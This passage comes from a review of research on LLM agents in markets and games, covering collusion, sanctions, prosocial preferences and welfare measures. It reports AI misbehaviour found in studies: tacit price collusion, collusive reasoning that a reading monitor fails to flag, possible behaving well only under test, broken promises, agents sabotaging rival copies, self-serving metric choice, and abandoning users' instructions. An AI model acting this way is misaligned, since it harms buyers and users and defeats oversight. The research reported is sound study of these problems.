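The damages grew with the amount and duration of the overcharge. The agents were not told about the damages and saw only lower profits. A search of their notes found no clear sign that they suspected a regulator, so the lower prices must have come from the change in profits. Teo's agents, who apparently also faced unexplained losses, did not contribute more as a result. This may be because Garra's agents could reduce their losses by lowering their prices, whereas the punishment in Teo's game often fell on those who had contributed most.

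More sellers can make a regulator less necessary. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices were 36 percent too high with three LLM agents, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five.

Fines worked much less well in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), which used a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 in almost the same market. The same model, acting as a "Warden", decided the fines. The average price fell only from 1.67 to 1.64, well within the margin of error. Telling the agents to avoid collusion raised the price to 1.90, close to the monopoly price of 1.93, but each firm's average profit fell from 27.4 to 24.4 a round, so buyers and sellers both lost. GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions. The most effective remedy was adjusting the model's internal activations while it reasoned, which lowered the price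 to 1.49.

### Changing the rules or changing the agents

Researchers disagree about which of these approaches to rely on. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for an ICML 2026 workshop, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that safety research must evaluate agent societies as governed systems. Their premises are that agents that behave well individually can still do harm together, and that current training, which aims at appropriate responses to people, does not solve the problem of sharing resources with other agents. They want researchers to test whether sanctions are understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, but they don't call for more punishment. They also want researchers to sustain beneficial cooperation instead of maximising cooperation of every kind.

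A companion to the market study, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), makes the stronger claim that well-calibrated sanctions can make compliance each agent's best choice, whatever its goals.

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that rules alone cannot achieve this. (Huang and two of the other researchers also worked on the position paper, so the two sides overlap.) A rule can depend only on what its enforcer can observe, and must treat situations alike if the enforcer cannot tell them apart. Sometimes no single action is best in all of those situations. Huang and colleagues assume that, under every available rule, there is some chance of a situation in which selfish agents have no equilibrium that is best for the group. Let $W^*$ be the best possible total payoff and $W_M$ the best total that selfish agents can reach in equilibrium under rule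 $M$. Then on average

$$\mathbb{E}[W^* - W_M] > 0$$

The result follows almost immediately from the assumption, so the real question is how often the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when a contract can cover everything that matters, or when unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. Their remedy is to give each agent $i$ a prosocial preference:

$$V_i = u_i + \lambda W$$

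Here $u_i$ is the agent's own payoff, $W$ is the total payoff of all players, and $\lambda$ is the weight the agent gives that total. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the best outcome for the group becomes an equilibrium, even in cases where no rule could make it one.

They tested this with five models in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player also chose how much effort to put in. Contracts could depend on whether a player cooperated but not on its effort. The table gives an efficiency score, where 100 percent means the best possible total.

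| Instruction to the agents | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0.0% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| Neither instruction | 9.2% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Maximise the group's total | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Selfish agents kept to the enforced contracts but saved on effort, as the theory predicts. The bottom row mostly shows that models follow an instruction to maximise the total. The middle row fits the argument less well, because agents given neither instruction achieved most of the possible gain once they had made an agreement, even one that nobody enforced.

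Huang and colleagues also ran a fishing game based on AgentElect. Replacing selfish agents with prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons. In a lake with predictable regrowth, enforced contracts lowered the catch by 28 tons, because agents set catch limits that were far too cautious and rarely revised them. A good contract was possible in that lake, so the loss came from poor drafting rather than the limitation that the theorem describes.

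### Prosocial towards whom?

The market results support the position paper's first premise, since the ungoverned firms divided the market without being told to, while each was doing its job. The results give less support to the claim that sanctions work whatever the agents' goals, because nearly a quarter of the governed runs still showed strong or severe collusion.

They also illustrate the problem that Huang and colleagues describe. A rule based on market shares cannot distinguish a cartel that raises prices from specialisation that lowers them. In this case, though, the regulator could have used a better rule based on prices, as Garra's damages were, so the failure does not show that rules in general are inadequate.

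Prosocial preferences have a more basic problem in a market. The players in these experiments are the sellers, and the buyers are represented only by a formula that sets the price. If $W$ covers only the players, prosocial sellers care about each other's profits but not the buyers' surplus. In the toy market, each seller would then produce $12(1+\lambda)/(3+4\lambda)$ units. If $W$ also included the buyers' surplus, each would produce $12(1+\lambda)/(3+2\lambda)$.

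| Weight on the total ($\lambda$) | Units made, counting sellers only | Units made, counting buyers too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| Very large | 6.0 | 12.0 |

Sellers who care only about each other form the cartel without any agreement or threat. Each earns more than it would by competing, as Huang and colleagues promise for prosocial agents. Their experiments could not reveal this danger because nobody outside the group had anything to lose. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that legitimate human authorities should decide what a group of agents is for. In a market, that includes deciding whether buyers' interests count.

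Giving agents a goal that favours buyers lowers prices. In *Collusion Risks*, agents told to minimise the price set it at 1.32, below the competitive price of 1.47, and each firm's profit fell from 27.4 to 15.0 a round. The written prohibition in *Institutional AI* was a weaker test of changing agents' goals, because it left the goal of maximising profit in place.

But a firm has little reason to choose an agent that gives away its profits. In the toy market, sellers who put a very large weight on everyone's welfare would charge nothing. Someone would have to require firms to use agents that compete, and that requirement is itself an institution. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that agents pass a certification test before they make market decisions. Regulators would judge them by the prices and profits they achieve against a variety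 of competitors, rather than by their written reasoning, which is unreliable evidence. The researchers steered the model from nearly competitive prices to strong collusion, and another model that read its reasoning rated it about equally likely to be colluding throughout. A firm would lose its certificate if it changed the prompt or retrained the model. But an agent might recognise the test and compete only while it lasted, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits in the laboratory but not on the road.

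## How welfare should be measured under an institution

A certification test for trading agents has to define good behaviour, and the definition matters because low prices help buyers at the sellers' expense. Experiments on sanctions, leaders and votes also have to choose how to measure welfare, since an institution can look like a success by one measure and a failure by another.

### What the common measures leave out

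| Measure | What it counts | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | Decisions classed as cooperative | How much each agent gave, and what sanctions cost |
| Total contributions | Tokens paid into the pot | What sanctions cost, and whether the pot creates value |
| Total payoff | What the members have left | Who has it, and what happens to outsiders |
| Nash welfare | The product of the members' gains over a baseline | Outsiders |
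| Survival | How long the resource lasts | How much the group harvests |
| Equality | How evenly members share | How much there is to share |

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine language models keep public promises in six one-off games. They sorted the broken promises by who gained and who lost, so they needed a measure of group welfare for each game. For the public goods game they used total contributions, which works because the group's total payoff always rises with them. Each of the $n$ players starts with 5 tokens and contributions are multiplied by 1.5, so the group ends up with $5n$ tokens plus half of what it contributed.

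Contributions are a reliable measure of a group's welfare only when nobody can punish and the multiplier is above 1. With a punishment stage, sanctions could leave two groups that contribute equally with very different payoffs. At the multiplier of 0.75 that Niranjani and colleagues tried, each contribution lowers the group's total payoff, so the poorest possible group would get the highest score.

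Some of the other welfare scores match the players' payoffs less well. In the weakest-link game, each player earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own effort, and the welfare score is the lowest effort. Three players who all choose an effort of 1 earn 3 points in total. If two of them raise their effort to 5, the total falls to −13, but the welfare score is still 1. In another game, a bar is pleasant only if fewer than half the players go. When two of four players go, the bar counts as overcrowded under the payoff rule, so each of the two loses 5 points, but it does not count as overcrowded under the welfare score.

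Shi and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions of welfare could move some lies from one category to another. Their findings about whether the lies hurt the group depend on the welfare score, but their main figure, that models broke their promises in 56.6 percent of scenarios, does not.

Cooperation rates can also depend on the scale of the payoffs. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and multiplied all the penalties by a constant between 0.01 and 1,000. This doesn't change the incentives, but Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 percent, and the other models' rates varied by 8 to 24 percentage points. At the two smallest scales, agents running on all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. A difference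 in cooperation between two studies may therefore come from the size of the numbers in the prompt.

### Whether anyone ends up worse off

Total payoff, after subtracting the cost of sanctions, is the best single summary of what a group has gained, but it can rise while some members lose. In CoopEval's public goods game, for instance, the average payoff rose with contracts, but Claude agents averaged less than they would have earned if nobody had contributed.

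Nash welfare is more sensitive to such losses. If member $i$ earns $u_i$ and has a baseline of $d_i$, it is

$$\prod_i (u_i - d_i)$$

Suppose an institution has two members, each with a baseline of zero. Payoffs of 10 and 10 give a Nash welfare of 100, and payoffs of 16 and 4 give 64, although the total is 20 in both cases. Payoffs of 24 and 0 have a higher total but a Nash welfare of zero.

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) uses Nash welfare to measure outcomes in a version of the board game Diplomacy, in which seven countries compete for territory. In the standard game, the players' total payoff is fixed. In the new version, countries also earn points each year for keeping fewer military units than their territory supports. Groups of agents running on GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 achieved higher Nash welfare than random play, mostly by disarming. Most of the agents were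 also easy to exploit. The paper measures this separately because welfare among peaceful agents doesn't show what happens when one of them attacks.

They set every baseline to zero. A more natural baseline for judging an institution is what each member would have earned without it, but the product can then give misleading results. Heavy punishment left some groups of LLM agents with less than they would have earned if everyone had free ridden. Two members who are each 5 tokens below their baseline contribute −5 × −5 = 25 to the product, the same as if both were 5 tokens above it. The definition therefore requires that nobody falls below the baseline, but whether anyone does is what a study of punishment has to find out. One member exactly at the baseline also makes the whole product zero, however well the others do.

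Wyse and colleagues used a simpler check in their game where players negotiated their own contracts. Alongside the players' joint score and its distribution, they recorded how often the outcome was better for at least one player and worse for neither than in the game without contracts. This avoids weighing one player's gain against another's loss. It may be too strict for sanctions, because an effective penalty usually leaves a habitual free rider worse off, and few people would consider that a reason to abolish the penalty.

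### Equal earnings can mean equal poverty

The usual equality score subtracts the Gini coefficient from 1. For $n$ agents with payoffs $R_i$, it is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2n\sum_i R_i}$$

This score is misleading by itself. For example, the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma that Han and colleagues used are penalties, so a lower total is better.

| Choices | Penalties | Total penalty | Equality |
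|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 and 2 | 4 | 1.0 |
| One defects | 0 and 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Both defect | 6 and 6 | 12 | 1.0 |

Equality is perfect in both the best and the worst outcome. Han and colleagues found that it forms a V shape when plotted against welfare. An institution that moves a group from mutual defection towards cooperation may therefore lower equality at first, and one that leaves everyone badly off can raise it.

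The score is also hard to compare between experiments. If one agent in a group of $n$ gets everything, equality is $1/n$, which is 0.5 in a group of two but 0.125 in a group of eight. Giving every agent the same extra endowment raises the score. Two agents who earn 10 and 0 tokens score 0.5, but if each also receives 20 tokens, they score 0.9 with the same gap between them. Negative payoffs, which are common where agents can punish, can push the score outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, payoffs of 30 and −20 give an equality of −1.5.

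Equality is still useful for detecting a subgroup that gains at the others' expense. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), giving agents a secret communication channel lowered equality from 0.741 to 0.595 in a bluffing game. In Cleanup, where agents must keep a shared river clean, equality fell from 0.937 to 0.670.

Agents can also earn the same amount while doing unequal work. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), which also uses Cleanup, therefore separately measures how evenly agents share the work for the public good. This measure adds little in the standard public goods game, where agents who contribute more automatically earn less, but it matters when payoffs don't include the effort of contributing.

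### When more cooperation means less welfare

In *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, Han, Duong and Perc (2024) asked whether the incentive that produces the most cooperation also leaves a population best off. They used a mathematical model rather than LLM agents.

In the model, 50 players play a Prisoner's Dilemma with one another. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector earns 2. Sometimes a player compares payoffs with another and may copy that player's strategy, by the same rule as in the diner's dilemma. Occasionally a player switches strategy at random. The researchers calculated the population's long-run levels of cooperation and welfare.

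An outside institution can reward cooperators or punish defectors. Call the change in the target's payoff the impact, $s$, and the impact per token spent the efficiency, $a$. Each reward or punishment then costs the institution $s/a$. Welfare is the players' total payoff minus the institution's spending. If a share $x$ of the players cooperates, welfare per player is

$$W_{\text{punish}} = x - (1-x)\left(s + \frac{s}{a}\right), \qquad W_{\text{reward}} = x + x\left(s - \frac{s}{a}\right)$$

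The first term in each formula is $x$ because each cooperator gives up 1 and provides 2 to others, a net gain of 1. Punishment reduces welfare by both the target's loss and the institution's spending. A reward reduces welfare by the institution's spending but increases it by the recipient's gain, and the two cancel out if the efficiency is 1.

The table shows how this can produce an intermediate optimum. The cooperation rates are invented for illustration and are the same for rewards and punishments.

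| Impact | Cooperation | Welfare, punishment with efficiency 3 | Welfare, reward with efficiency 0.7 | Welfare, reward with efficiency 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.17 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 85% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.63 | 0.13 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 92% | 0.60 | −0.26 | 2.76 |
| 5 | 93% | 0.46 | −1.06 | 4.03 |

Cooperation is highest at an impact of 5, but punishment produces the most welfare at an impact of 2. Raising the impact from 2 to 5 adds only 0.03 to welfare through extra cooperation, while the welfare lost by punishing the remaining defectors rises from 0.27 to 0.47 per player because each defector loses much more. Weak punishment is the worst choice here because half the players still defect and the institution punishes all of them.

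The inefficient reward also has an intermediate optimum, because the institution spends 1.43 tokens for each token a cooperator receives. With the efficient reward, a cooperator receives three tokens for each one the institution spends, so welfare keeps rising even after cooperation stops responding to larger rewards.

In the researchers' calculations, rewards and punishments of equal efficiency produced the same amount of cooperation, but rewards gave positive welfare over a much wider range of settings. With an efficiency of 3, the best punishment had an impact of about 1.6, and about 80 percent of players cooperated. With an efficiency of 0.7, the best reward had an impact of about 1.2, and about 50 percent cooperated.

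The published optimum for punishment looks rather low. At those values the formula gives a welfare of 0.37 per player, and an impact of 2 would give higher welfare if it raised cooperation to just 83 percent. Cooperation and welfare can peak at different impacts regardless of the exact figure.

Han, Duong and Perc also studied peer incentives, where some cooperators give up 1 unit of payoff to punish a defector or reward a fellow cooperator. Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward, but reward produced more welfare in most cases. Welfare usually fell when punishment did more harm to the defector for the same sacrifice by the punisher.

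Part of the advantage of rewards is built into the payoffs. If a reward takes 1 from the giver and adds 5 to the recipient, two rewarders who meet earn 5 each, compared with 1 from cooperation alone. The Hierarchical Game's managers could create tokens in a similar way. Cooperation rates also need careful interpretation. When players give little weight to payoffs in copying one another, about two thirds of them cooperate however strong the incentive is, because two of the three available strategies are cooperative.

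A more serious objection is that the model assumes a reward and a fine of the same size change behaviour equally. In Gürerk's experiments with people, punishment raised later contributions, but rewards had no reliable effect. If LLM agents also respond less to rewards, the table should show less cooperation under rewards, and punishment could do better than rewards. Alsobay and colleagues also found that the ratio of a punishment's impact to its cost hardly predicted its effect on people's welfare, whereas this ratio is decisive in the model.

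### An incentive that just cancels the temptation

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, derived exact formulas for a similar model. Two of the three researchers behind the earlier study took part. In their donation game, a cooperator pays $c$ to give another player $b$. In a population of $N$, a player gains

$$c + \frac{b}{N-1}$$

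by defecting. The second term is there because players do not meet themselves, so a defector has slightly more cooperators to meet.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that welfare is highest when the incentive is either zero or close to the level whose impact equals the gain from defecting. The nonzero optimum gets closer to that level as payoffs influence copying more strongly. With 100 players, $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, the gain from defecting is 1.02. To maximise welfare, an institution whose rewards have an efficiency of 0.8 should therefore spend either nothing or about 1.28 per cooperator.

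The best amount of punishment was often zero. With $b = 2$, $c = 1$ and an efficiency of 0.6, a punishment that cancels the temptation to defect takes 1.02 from each defector and costs the institution 1.70. Total welfare therefore falls by 2.72 for every defector, while each cooperator adds only 1. The case chosen to make punishment worthwhile set the benefit of cooperation at 25 times its cost, with $b = 5$ and $c = 0.2$. Each cooperator then adds 4.8 to total welfare, and each punished defector reduces it by only 0.67.

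Nguyen and colleagues also prove a condition under which reward does at least as well as punishment at every strength. With 100 players and equally efficient incentives, an efficiency of about 0.09 is enough, even though about 91 percent of the money is then lost. The theorem compares incentives with the same impact, not the same spending, although they describe it as holding "for any given budget". If 90 percent of players cooperate, rewarding every cooperator takes nine times as many payments as punishing every defector, so an institution that cannot raise that much money may still have to punish.

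How the study adds up welfare also affects its first result. The calculation covers everyone's welfare from the moment one player in a uniform population switches strategy until the population is uniform again, so it leaves out the time when everyone cooperates or everyone defects. A long contest between the two strategies therefore counts for more than a short one, and contests last longest when neither strategy has an advantage, which is when the incentive cancels the temptation.

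In the model, with 100 players and payoffs that influence copying very strongly, the contest lasts nearly twice as long at the balance point as with a slightly stronger reward. The stronger reward raises the average share of cooperators during the contest from 50 to 54 percent, but lowers the summed welfare by about 40 percent because the contest ends sooner. An institution that wants a well-off population is unlikely to see a quick victory for cooperation as a loss. Han, Duong and Perc avoid this problem by averaging over all the states of the population, including those in which every player uses the same strategy.

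### Multiplying cooperation by autonomy

Payoffs do not show how an institution gets its members to cooperate. de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, propose an Ethical Cooperation Score that penalises cooperation obtained by manipulation:

$$\text{score} = \text{cooperation} \times \text{autonomy} \times \text{integrity} \times \text{fairness}$$

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. Integrity concerns whether the messages influencing the agents are truthful, and fairness concerns how evenly the influence falls on different agents. If integrity and fairness are both 1, a group with cooperation of 0.90 and autonomy of 0.70 scores 0.63, while a group with cooperation of 0.77 and autonomy of 0.98 scores 0.75.

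The researchers tested the score in a simulated network of 80 agents. Every ten steps, a language model proposed ways to persuade the agents to cooperate, and the simulation added manipulative alternatives. Without limits, the program always picked a fear-based message and aimed it at the best-connected agents. A filter removed messages that used fear, falsehood or too much pressure. Full governance added a preference for gentler messages, weakened their effect by 30 percent and made it fade faster.

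| Rules | Cooperation | Autonomy | Integrity | Fairness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.873 | 0.867 | 0.959 | 0.888 | 0.645 |
| Filter only | 0.802 | 0.960 | 0.988 | 0.964 | 0.733 |
| Full governance | 0.770 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.982 | 0.741 |

The choice of factors and their equal weighting are value judgements. De Curtò and de Zarzà defend multiplying the factors on the grounds that pressure, falsehood and unfairness are separate ways for influence to go wrong, and that success on one should not make up for failure on another. If the factors were added instead, a high cooperation rate could hide a collapse in autonomy.

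Multiplication only partly prevents this. A factor of zero makes the whole score zero, but otherwise a high factor can still offset a low one. A group with perfect cooperation and an autonomy of 0.76 would narrowly beat the group with a cooperation of 0.77 and an autonomy of 0.98. Someone who thinks autonomy must never fall below 0.9 would need to set a separate minimum.

Raising cooperation to a power above 1 gives it more weight in the welfare score, which tests how much the results depend on weighting the components equally. Full governance scores below the filter once that power exceeds about 1.3, and below no limits once it exceeds about 2.1. People who disagree moderately about the value of cooperation can therefore still agree that manipulation should be limited, but they may disagree about which of the two limits is better. The difference between full governance and the filter was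 also small enough to be due to chance across five runs of the simulation with different random seeds.

How to measure each factor is another judgement. Let $e$ be an agent's exposure to influence and $s$ its susceptibility. The simulation sets autonomy to

$$1 - 0.18 \times \text{average of } (e \times s)$$

and the same product, $e \times s$, makes an agent more likely to cooperate. Persuasion thus reduces autonomy by definition, and an honest moral appeal reduces it as much as an equally strong scare story. The number 0.18 sets how much. Halving it would cut full governance's lead over no limits by nearly half.

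Fairness is just as open to dispute. Full governance treated agents most evenly by the published fairness score, but least evenly by the Gini coefficient of their exposure to influence, which was 0.254 compared with 0.198 without limits. The gap in exposure between the best-connected agents and the rest was much smaller under full governance, but average exposure fell by a larger proportion, so the Gini coefficient rose. Most people would probably care more about the absolute gap here, since an agent doesn't benefit when others are manipulated as much as it is.

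The score also leaves out payoffs, so it does not show when a group is cooperating freely and honestly on something worthless. It can still be used to compare ways of persuading the same agents to cooperate.

### Who chooses the measure

When measures disagree, whoever chooses between them may also decide the winner. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents did this themselves. The company told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Copies of every model tested sabotaged one another, for example by locking accounts and running scripts that repeatedly shut down a rival's work.

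In several runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents settled the conflict with a tournament to see which language performed best. The agent assigned to Rust, a language known for speed, had looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. In its private reasoning it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". Rust won, and the agents assigned to Go and TypeScript abandoned their users' instructions.

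Speed is a sensible thing to compare, and at most one of the three users could have got what they asked for. But a user might have asked for TypeScript because their staff could maintain it, and the tournament didn't take that into account. Anthropic classed 98 percent of the 120 Mythos 5 runs as ending in a truce, which requires only that all the agents agree to the settlement. By that measure the tournament was a success, even though two of the three users lost a decision they had no part in. The agents' agreement is therefore a poor guide to the users' interests.

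Researchers can also have a stake in which measure is used. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested their own company's protocol and registered their hypotheses in advance. Registration makes it harder to change the measure after seeing the results, but researchers can still choose one that suits their product from the start. They counted crimes, which their protocol is good at blocking. They also reported deaths, so readers can see that agents died in some runs that had no crimes.

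Borah reports survival, total payoff, efficiency and the leader's share side by side. Publishing several measures like this makes it easier to notice when one has been chosen because it gives a favourable result. For an institution with sanctions, the most useful set would probably include the total payoff after all costs, the result for the worst-off member and the effect on outsiders. A single score is easier for a program to optimise, which is one reason Han, Duong and Perc give for using total welfare. They add that a fairer distribution may sometimes be worth a lower total.

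Someone still has to decide how much lower, and the people who bear the consequences have a better claim to do so than the agents or their developers. Some of the agents in Anthropic's experiment left that decision to them. These agents cleaned up their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in.
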